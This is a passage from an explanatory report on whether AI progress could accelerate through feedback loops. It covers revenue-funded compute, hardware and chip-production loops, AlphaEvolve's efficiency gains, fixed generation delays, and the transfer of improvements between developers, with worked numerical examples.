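Those expectations weakened in the autumn. Morningstar reported that technology shares fell at the end of October, after weak results from Intel and Amazon added to worries about AI spending (*Tech Stocks Sell Off as Intel, Amazon Earnings Spook Investors*, 2026). By November 17, Barmann was calling the period "just about the worst time for the AI industry in recent memory" (*Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, 2026).

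Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reported expected proceeds in early November of about $100 billion and a company value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A week later, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Reportedly Retracts Nearly $70 Bln IPO Plan* (2026) reported expected proceeds of nearly $70 billion. By then, some investors were discussing a value of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). OpenAI had already postponed its sale, probably until 2027, a decision Barmann thought looked increasingly wise.

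The two estimates differ by $30 billion, which would pay for about nine months of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter rate, or most of the $38 billion cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre. The estimates came from unofficial reports, so the fall in the market may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic could also absorb a shortfall of that size, since at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it was committed to pay over the following year.

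Lower share prices would therefore affect AI progress only after a delay. Chips would keep arriving under signed contracts, but there would be fewer new commitments, and a year or more later developers would have less compute than they otherwise would have had. The effect would be larger if revenue also stalled. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable costs, was about $2.5 billion for the quarter, or 15 percent of revenue. With flat revenue and no outside money, that would pay for a one-time increase of about 25 percent in compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has been growing fourfold a year.

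### How fast compute is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's other published figure, 3.3-fold a year, is the growth since 2022 in the total computing power of all existing AI chips, so it includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow towards the same rate.

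Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the two main causes of this growth. The large cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and each dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power than it did a year before. Together, these produce 2.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured rate.

If training compute follows the world's supply, the slowdown would roughly halve the yearly capability gain from compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points, so sixfold growth would add nearly 12 points a year and 2.5-fold growth about 6.

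The leading developers have so far avoided this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. If the supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, they will reach that share in three years.

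After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply does. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion, four doublings would bring that spending to about 15 percent of the present world economy. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then made the economy grow much faster.

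### One round of the loop

The strength of the loop depends on how much further revenue a developer gains when it earns a little more and spends the usual share on compute. Calculating this still requires one missing number, the extra revenue from each additional point of capability.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 16-fold, or four doublings, between the start of 2025 and August 2026. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points on the index. Nobody has measured how much of the revenue growth came from better models and how much came from customers catching up with what models could already do. If better models caused all of it, each point raised revenue by about 19 percent. If they caused two of the four doublings, each point raised revenue by about 9 percent.

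Suppose Anthropic's revenue then rises by 10 percent:

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $6.8 billion a year | Reported revenue at the third-quarter rate; the 10 percent rise is assumed |
| Spent on compute | 58 percent, or $3.9 billion | Estimated for the whole quarter; assumed to hold for the extra revenue |
| Extra training compute | 10 percent | Assumes that training keeps its share and chip prices stay the same |
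| Gain in capability | 0.6 points | Estimated from past models |
| Revenue that comes back | $3.8 billion a year | Assumes that better models caused half of past revenue growth |
| The same, at most | $7.7 billion a year | Assumes that they caused all of it |

Each extra dollar of revenue brings back between 55 cents and $1.15. It brings back a full dollar when a point raises revenue by about 17 percent, which is near the top of the range.

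80,000 Hours gives a more confident answer, based on a shorter argument. Developers have been increasing their compute three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, so revenue seems to grow faster than the compute that produces it. But better algorithms and new customers also raised revenue over those years, so the comparison overstates the effect of compute.

The assumption about chip prices is probably too generous. Todd notes that the price of renting compute, which usually falls about 30 percent a year, rose 30 percent in four months in early 2026. Epoch AI reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, while supply capacity was growing three- to fourfold. Anthropic says in its filing that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. A single developer with more money can outbid its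 rivals for chips, but if all developers have more money and the supply is fixed, they bid up the price and get no more chips than they would have otherwise. If 10 percent more spending buys only 5 percent more compute, the extra spending brings back about half as much revenue as it would if prices hadn't risen.

Chip rents could go much higher. Todd estimates that an H100 rents for around $2 an hour and can run about ten GPT-5-level workers. If AI could fully replace a remote worker, competition for chips might push the rent towards an American office worker's wage, perhaps $50 an hour. Developers would earn far more and pay much of it to chip owners. The owners could spend that money on more data centres, but building them takes longer than renting more chips.

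Growing customer demand can also take compute away from training, though the table assumes that training keeps its share. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving paying users today and training the model it hopes to sell next year. Newer chips ease this choice somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

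### Adding money to the research loop

Even if the money loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, it could strengthen the research loop enough to make AI progress accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to cover this. In the extended model, better AI raises output, meaning either one company's revenue or a whole economy's production. Output pays for more compute and generates more data. Some of the compute trains larger models, and some is used for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. AI progress accelerates if the strengths of all these routes add up to more than 1.

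The paper doesn't estimate the sum, which requires five elasticities that aren't needed for the research loop alone. Figures from this section and earlier ones allow a rough estimate. It assumes that human labour accounts for 55 percent of research and experiment compute for 45 percent, as in Greenblatt's formula; that AI raises researchers' productivity by 9 percent per point; and that better models caused half of past revenue growth. It leaves out data and the compute for running AI researchers because nobody has published enough to estimate them.

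| Route | If chip prices stay the same | If higher prices absorb half of the extra spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research directly | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Revenue pays for training compute | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Revenue pays for experiments | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1.13 | 0.72 |

The research loop alone has less than a third of the strength needed to reach the threshold of 1. Including the money AI earns can bring the total to the threshold, depending heavily on how quickly the chip industry responds to higher spending. Even a total above 1 would be a weaker result than self-sustaining acceleration, because compute would have to keep growing, paid for with AI revenue.

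The industry's record is evidence against the higher total. If the loop from revenue to compute had been stronger than 1, growth in compute should have sped up. Instead, it slowed sharply after 2023 and has been steady or slowing since. Delay may be part of the reason, since little of the revenue from 2026 has been turned into data centres yet. Cunningham and colleagues focused on the research loop partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower.

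### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, follows the loop through the whole world economy in three parts. The first converts investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The second converts effective compute into automated work. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more compute for running models supplies more digital workers for each of those tasks. The third calculates how much the economy produces with people, AI and other capital, and how much of that output goes back into AI.

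80,000 Hours uses GATE as its example of a slower takeoff, in which growth accelerates gradually over 5 to 20 years. Users can change most of GATE's inputs, so the model produces a range of futures. One important input is how much effective compute full automation requires, which strongly affects when growth accelerates. Another is how well abundant work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others.

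Output also depends on what happens to displaced workers. GATE covers two extremes, in which they all move to the remaining tasks or all stop working. The earlier example, in which AI did half of the tasks and output could double, assumed that they all moved. If they had all stopped working, output wouldn't have risen, because the remaining tasks would have had no more workers than before.

GATE also assumes that a single planner sets investment to maximize the value of total consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows the future, so it would never overbuild by mistake or stop building because stock prices fell for a week. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation needs and lets them learn from results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. That setting is more relevant after the autumn of 2026,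 because the basic version calculates how much would be worth investing, which may be far more than lenders will lend.

The model also leaves out data shortages. If AI can learn some jobs only by doing them, as Reed argues, GATE's predicted dates for automating those jobs will be too early.

### Broad automation or software alone

The researcher Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, thinks compute and broad automation will drive progress more than automated research will. He and Matthew Barnett set out much of the case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Research needs experiments and equipment as well as thinking, so if AI supplies far more thinking, shortages of the other two soon limit research. Doing all of a researcher's job also takes a wide range of abilities, and an AI that had them could already do many other jobs. Those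 jobs make up a far larger part of the economy than research does, so automating them would bring in more of the money and physical capital that further progress needs.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, much later than the AI Futures Project's forecast. Erdil still gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

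People who expect software progress to be enough reply that AI research suits current models unusually well, because it is done on computers and its results are easy to measure. AI could therefore take over research while it was still poor at most other jobs. 80,000 Hours describes a case where 10 million digital researchers become 300 million smarter ones in less than a year, with little change outside the data centre. The money to build more chips would come afterwards. In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated that such a loop would most likely fit three years of progress into one, and possibly as many as ten.

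The disagreement depends mostly on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle. Some evidence from 2026 favours the software side. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast while growth in the world's compute was not speeding up, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But Anthropic may have made the faster research possible by giving it more compute for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, which would support Erdil's view.

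A fall in investment would hurt Erdil's route more than the software route, because each round of Erdil's requires buying new chips. The software route could continue on the chips developers already have, if they could afford to run them, but it is more exposed to ideas getting harder to find. 80,000 Hours expects the money loop to stall too if AI stays confined to computers. Once everyone has a hundred AI experts checking every small decision, another chip would earn less than it costs, and further growth would depend on robots that can do physical work. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year.

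## Estimating AI's help with hardware and the delays in it

Revenue lets a developer buy more of the chips that manufacturers already make. AI could also help engineers design better chips and build more of them, which would give every buyer more compute for the same money. These improvements take much longer than software changes, so an estimate of this channel needs to include how long the effect is delayed as well as how strong it is.

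### Three loops

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides AI progress into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data and how a model uses compute while it works. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design that people now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make the chips.

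They estimate the chance that each loop would accelerate once AI did all the work in it, assuming regulation and other human obstacles didn't slow it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much room each loop has left. The delays vary even more than the chances. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the program that surrounds a model to decades for replacing the most advanced form of lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with light.

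| Loop | Time for one round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room left, in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to months | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Years for a new chip, decades for a new kind of lithography | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years for a new factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The loop most likely to accelerate is therefore also among the slowest. Acceleration here means only that each step takes less time than the one before. Davidson and colleagues illustrate it with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth accelerated for most of those two thousand years, but for most of that time the change would have been too slow for anyone alive to notice.

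### Where the chances come from

All three chances depend on the return to research, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

For software, Davidson and colleagues use a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and conclude that acceleration is about as likely as not. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses the same estimate and range but puts the chance at about 60 percent. The ten-point difference suggests how much judgement goes into these figures.

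The estimate for chip technology starts from historical data on how much computing a dollar buys, which suggest a return of about 5 to all the inputs to hardware research. Davidson and colleagues assume that people's thinking makes up 60 percent of those inputs and things like equipment make up the rest, so they reduce the return to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips let a developer run more AI researchers and train smarter ones. They lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and then lower it again by an unspecified amount because experts think the current kind of chip is approaching its limits.

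The 60 percent is an assumption and the later adjustments are rough, but the return would still be above 1 after several sizeable errors. Before the doubling, for example, it would fall below 1 only if the share of thinking were below 20 percent. They give only a 65 percent chance to a return they call comfortably above 1, so most of their doubt must be about whether the historical pattern will continue.

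They don't measure the return for chip production. They argue that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, which gives a return of 1, and that any improvement the robots make to their own technology would raise it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The highest of the three chances therefore has the least data behind it. It also assumes robots that can do every job in building a chip factory, so it can't be used to predict when the loop will start.

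Because returns add up when loops run together, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together and at 90 percent for all three loops. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would be 82.5 percent. The lower figure of 75 percent makes sense if the loops tend to succeed or fail together, for instance because they would all be weaker if extra intelligence helped little with research.

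The most important assumption for both hardware loops is that a lack of highly skilled workers is the main thing holding back physical technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions this, though it describes very fast AI improvement as quite plausible once AI does all AI research. If the main constraint is equipment, materials or waiting for results, a million expert chip designers would add much less than the historical return suggests.

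### How much room is left

Forethought estimates how much AI software could improve by comparing models with people. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations. Forethought expected training GPT-6 to take about 10^29, so matching human efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10^4 and 10^10, because people spend little of their lives studying and the brain did not evolve for AI research. The estimated total improvement therefore ranges from 10^9-fold to 10^15-fold, with 10^12 in the middle on a logarithmic scale.

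The estimate for chips has a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's limit is the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit. If one operation erases about ten bits, a chip could do at most about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, roughly three million times what chips do now. Reaching that limit would take a different technology, since the present kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold. Forethought notes that computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go beyond the limit.

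Energy is the constraint on production. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimate, so their use could grow about 100-fold before reaching 10 to 30 percent. The remaining room for growth comes from capturing 3,000 times as much energy with solar power on Earth. Collecting all the sun's output in space would allow a billionfold more.

At recent rates, these limits are a long way off. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, so a trillionfold improvement would take 25 years. The computing power of new chips has grown 2.5-fold a year. The two hardware limits multiply to a hundred-billionfold increase, which would take 28 years at that rate. The nearer limits may matter sooner. Improving present chips 200-fold and increasing their electricity use 100-fold would together take about eleven years at the current pace, or about one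 year if growth were ten times as fast.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

The best-documented case of AI improving the systems it runs on is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built to search for better programs. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how the search works. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a test that scores each version. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from a database and shows them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini language models, which suggest edits. It then runs each edited program, scores it and adds it to the database. It runs the quickest tests first, so only promising versions go on to tests that take hours.

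*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation and the test determining which programs survive. AlphaEvolve also keeps a variety of programs, because the current best one may be a dead end. Its best-known result, a method for multiplying certain matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, improved on a record from 1969.

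In separate experiments, AlphaEvolve got worse results when Novikov and colleagues gave Gemini the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on earlier versions, and when they used only a small language model. A better Gemini should therefore make AlphaEvolve better. AlphaEvolve has also made Gemini cheaper to train, which completes the loop, but how strong the loop is remains an open question.

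### Scheduling in data centres

Google's scheduling software assigns each incoming job to a machine with enough free processors and memory. If a machine runs out of processors, its remaining memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to rank the available machines. In the rule it found, c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, m is the share of its free memory, and the machine's score is:

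−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, so m is only 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, because running it on the second would leave 72 gigabytes of memory free but only 2 processors to use that memory.

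AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulation of Google's data centres, and engineers checked the best one on recent workloads not used in the search. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that this rule "continuously" recovers an average of 0.7 percent of computing resources across the company, which is a lasting gain but not necessarily a growing one.

### Why a 23 percent gain became 1 percent

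AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small program that runs directly on the chip) that Gemini's training uses repeatedly. The kernel multiplies large matrices by dividing them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the block size. The kernel became 23 percent faster on average, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 percent.

The difference follows from how much of the training time the kernel takes. If a component takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total is:

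1 − p + p/s

With s = 1.23, a total of 0.99 implies that p is about 0.053. In a 100-day training run, the kernel would have taken 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 days after it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would leave 94.7 days of other work. A reported speedup in one component is therefore weak evidence of overall progress unless the report also gives that component's share of the time.

Together, the scheduling rule and the kernel amount to about 1.7 percent more compute for training. At the earlier estimate of 4.5 index points per doubling, that adds about a tenth of a point. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1.7 percent in less than a week. A developer would need about 70 separate improvements of 1 percent to double its effective compute, and each would have to come from a different part of the system or from a part that still had room to improve.

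The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say optimising such a kernel used to take several months of dedicated work and took AlphaEvolve days. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that the work used to take weeks, not months, but the reduction is large either way. It could let engineers optimise many kernels that nobody previously had time for. It also lets them adapt the code to a new chip sooner, so the chip is fully useful earlier.

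### Circuits, and what has happened since 2025

AlphaEvolve's first contribution to chip design was a proposal to remove unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies numbers on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU, but software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently, so the chip would have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. The result still showed that a language model could suggest a correct change to a circuit that experts had already optimised heavily.

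A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were routinely using the system in designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, described a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into those chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, a problem that had previously taken people months.

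Other companies can now use AlphaEvolve through Google's cloud service, so its wide deployment can now contribute to hardware progress. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used it to make its lithography simulations several times faster, which lets the company simulate larger parts of a chip. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, a far larger gain than the 1 percent at Google, perhaps because experts had spent less time on Klarna's code.

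These are successes that the seller chose to publish. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much faster AI made the new TPU or how much earlier the chip will be ready, and an estimate needs both numbers. The gain in speed would have to be large to matter soon. Each dollar has been buying about 30 percent more computing power every year. If AI raised that to 35 percent, a dollar would buy 4.5 times as much after five years instead of 3.7 times, and that difference is worth little more than one index point.

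AlphaEvolve also works only where software can score the result, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. Software can score much of circuit design, because a program can check whether a new circuit gives the right answers. It can score manufacturing processes only to the extent that simulations of them are accurate, and a company still has to make real chips to find out whether a new process works.

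### When doublings keep getting faster

Delays like these determine what kind of explosion is possible. Ord explains this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Like Yudkowsky's later version, it has AI researchers running on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

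By year 4, chip speed would therefore be unlimited. The calculation assumes that every step in each round speeds up with the chips, including making them and installing them in data centres.

Suppose instead that research takes eighteen months of the first two-year round, and that manufacture and installation take six months in every round, however fast the researchers are. The research for all the rounds then takes less than three years in total, but each round adds another six months of waiting.

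| Doublings completed | Years needed if everything speeds up | Years needed if six months stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | just under 4 | 8.0 |
| 20 | just under 4 | 13.0 |

With the fixed delay, chips at year 4 are four times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. The pace then settles at about two doublings a year. By year 10, chips are about 16,000 times as fast, compared with 32 times if every doubling had taken two years.

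Ord proves a general version of this. For growth to become unlimited by a fixed date, the generation times must add up to a finite total over infinitely many rounds, and the gains must add up to an infinite total. If generation times never fall below some minimum, even one minute, their total is infinite, and growth can't become unlimited by a fixed date however large the gains are.

Even if the length of each round shrinks towards zero, growth may not become unlimited by any fixed date. If the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length still grows forever, though very slowly, so growth stays finite at every date however large the gain in each round. If they take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total is two years, and the same modest gain in every round would produce unlimited growth by then.

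Growth can still be faster than exponential when the delay is fixed, as long as each round multiplies capability by more than the last. Suppose every round takes six months, and the rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Capability rises 1,024-fold in two years, and would rise almost 70 billionfold in four if the pattern continued. It stays finite on every date because each round still takes six months. But the doubling time falls from six months to three, then two, then one and a half, so someone tracking it might wrongly conclude that it would reach zero at a particular date.

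Many models of AI progress can't show this difference because they treat improvement as continuous, with no delay between a discovery and its use. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that help one another, where higher output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. That figure should be checked against the delays, since six years would allow only three rounds of chip development if each round took two years.

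Ord thinks an explosion would more plausibly go through stages. Growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle at a much faster but steady rate once the delays couldn't shrink any further, and then level off near some limit. Even the steady stage could be dangerous, because research that ran ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

The result also qualifies the earlier test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1. Ord considers a measured strength above 1 to be limited evidence of acceleration, because the measurement covers only the range observed so far. He would also look at whether the strength is rising or falling, and at how much further the generation time can shrink. He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training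 phase and the later phase in which software scores the models' attempts at problems.

### Training runs

Suppose a developer spends four months on research for each new model and three months training it. If AI made the research almost instantaneous, the developer could produce four models a year instead of fewer than two. After that, more help with research could improve each model but couldn't make new models arrive more often.

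Better algorithms can shorten training. If algorithmic efficiency tripled, the developer could either train an equally good model in one month or spend the full three months training a model about 7 index points better. Competition gives developers a reason to choose the better model, which leaves the delay unchanged. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten their own training, but Ord expects that even then training time would reach some minimum.

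Other software loops are much faster. Cursor updates its coding model every five hours, and an agent can rewrite the program around a model in seconds. Ord expects loops like these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same, because they change little of what makes AI good at research.

It is harder to say which delay limits the software loop as a whole. Developers test most ideas on small models and can add a faster kernel to a training run already under way, so these improvements don't have to wait for the next big model. The months of training matter most when the next discovery needs a more capable AI than the developer has, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

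### Chips and factories

Novikov and colleagues note that designing a new chip often takes years. If a company began designing a chip in December 2026 and had it working in data centres two years later, the chip would arrive after 2027, the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher. Chips that today's AI helps design from the start can therefore contribute little to meeting that date. Chips already far along in development can contribute, and so can better code for installed chips. AlphaEvolve's kernel and scheduling rule are software, so they made existing hardware more productive after only a short delay.

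The delays also affect how the loops combine. Suppose software has a return of 0.7 and chip technology 0.5, which together exceed the threshold. Software progress would slow while developers waited for each new generation of chips, then jump when it arrived. Adding the returns, as Davidson and colleagues do, gives the right answer about the long run but could be badly misleading about any particular year.

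Chip factories show even more clearly that growth can accelerate and still be slow. Suppose AI and robots could double the world's chip factories in three years, and each later doubling took 10 percent less time. This loop meets the test for acceleration, but its first five doublings, a 32-fold increase, would take more than twelve years. The computing power of new chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year without such a loop, which is fast enough to increase it 32-fold in less than four years. Chip production could therefore have an 80 percent chance of accelerating and still add almost nothing for a decade, even if investors pay for every factory.

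AI might help with construction before capable robots exist. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI could direct human workers, making them nearly as productive as today's best workers, or more productive. This needs only better thinking, so it could spread fairly quickly where workers and regulators accepted it, and a country with a large manufacturing workforce would gain the most. But people can work only so efficiently. If AI instructions cut the time to build a chip factory from three years to two, it would stay at about two years until robots could do the work.

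## Adding up improvements that pass between developers

Better chips reach every developer that can buy them, but a better training method at first speeds up research only at the company that developed it. If rivals learn the method, they may build on it and produce improvements that the original company can use. A group of developers could then accelerate together even if none of them could do so through its own improvements alone. Estimating this effect requires knowing how much each developer gains from the others' improvements as well as its own.

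### When a group accelerates and its members can't

An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies a similar test to AI research. When a developer's AI gets slightly better, it can help more with later research, but that research also gets harder because the developer has used up some of the available ideas. The recursive reproduction number, R, compares the two effects:

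R = χ × a / σ

The gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI could speed up research if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model. σ (sigma) is how much harder research becomes. Suppose an improvement could speed up research by 1.2 percent, half of that gain reaches the next model, and research becomes 0.8 percent harder. Then R = χa/σ = 0.5 × 1.2 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the improvement leads to three-quarters as much further improvement in the next round. Its effects die out because R is below 1, and they would grow if R were above 1.

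A company whose AI writes good code faster than people can review it has a high a and a low χ. It could raise R by speeding up review, even with the same model.

Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related condition. In their rough calibration for AI progress, each index point raises research productivity by 9 percent, where 15 percent was needed. That would put R at about 0.6.

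When there are several developers, Burtsev replaces R with a matrix. Each row lists what one developer gains from its own improvements and from those of the others. Suppose developers A and B each gain 0.7 from their own improvements, and A makes an improvement of size 1. The table shows the effects of A's improvement when each developer gains 0.2 from the other's improvements, and when each gains 0.4.

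| Round | A and B, gaining 0.2 from each other | Total | A and B, gaining 0.4 from each other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 and 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.53 and 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.65 and 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.30 and 1.30 | 2.59 |

The total changes by a factor of 0.9 or 1.1 every round. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the group amplifies improvements if it is above 1. Neither developer could amplify them alone. For example, an improvement that stayed inside A would shrink to 3 percent of its original size after ten rounds.

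The result differs if improvements flow in only one direction. When two developers return the same amount to themselves, the largest eigenvalue is that amount plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If B gains 0.8 from A and A gains nothing from B, the product is zero and the eigenvalue stays at 0.7. B does much better than it would alone, but A's improvements still die out. A would need to gain a little over 0.11 from B to bring the eigenvalue to 1.

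At the estimated R of 0.6, a follower that gained 0.8 from the leader would have to give 0.2 back for the pair to reach the threshold. In a larger group, each pair needs to exchange less. Five developers that each return 0.6 to themselves reach the threshold if each gains 0.1 from each of the other four, provided the four don't all pass on the same idea. The 0.6 may already include some of this transfer, because the 15 percent bar uses the growth of algorithmic efficiency across the field, and developers were copying one another at the time.

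### Delay limits how fast the gains can grow

In Burtsev's model, the effects of an improvement can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where τ (tau) is the generation time, or the length of a round, in years. If R is 1.2 and a round takes half a year, the cap is 0.182/0.5, or about 36 percent a year, compounded continuously. If a round takes two years, the cap is about 9 percent. More staff or compute can bring growth closer to the cap but can't raise the cap unless they also shorten the round or increase R.

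Transfer between developers may therefore raise R but also slow the rounds, since a rival has to notice an improvement, reproduce it and train a model with it. A single company with an R of 1.1 and three-month rounds would have a cap of about 38 percent, slightly higher than the cap for a group with an R of 1.2 and six-month rounds.

Burtsev simulates three arrangements of developers. In one, laboratories keep most improvements to themselves; in another, developers whose own self-improvement loops are weak share freely; and in the third, rival blocs spend more on research but exchange less. In the simulation, AI goes from broad competence to far greater ability in about six years with closed laboratories, four and a half with rival blocs, and under three with open exchange, even though the open developers put in 20 percent less research effort than the closed ones.

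These values are illustrative, like the 0.7 and 0.2 in the example. Burtsev chose them to show the effects of different arrangements, and nobody has measured the gain, the share that gets through, or how quickly research gets harder. Researchers would have to estimate all three for each developer, along with the length of a round and how much one developer's improvement speeds up another's research. The best evidence would come from tracking particular improvements from one company to the next, because benchmark scores can rise for many other reasons.

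The simulations also hold each developer's effort constant, although sharing could change it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories competing for a prize for being ahead. In that model, if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead by making them, and all slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. The model omits income from customers, which would give real laboratories another reason to keep improving. Still, complete openness could increase the transfers in Burtsev's matrix while reducing developers' effort.

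### Papers, tools and people

Developers learn a great deal from published work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed only five of them. Even five may overstate DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work. But the count gives a small refinement the same weight as the Transformer, so it doesn't measure how much of V3's quality came from other people's ideas.

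Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closer to estimating how much improvement passes between developers. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effects of compute, release date and developer. Between early 2023 and late 2024, the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, fell 7.5-fold across the field, or slightly more than threefold a year. They call this shared progress. But some of it may come from developers making the same discoveries separately, and only what they learned from one another belongs in the off-diagonal entries of Burtsev's matrix.

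Some ideas start outside the large companies and end up in major models. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds between May 2024 and March 2026. The contest produced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the Chinese company Moonshot later used in its large model Kimi K2.

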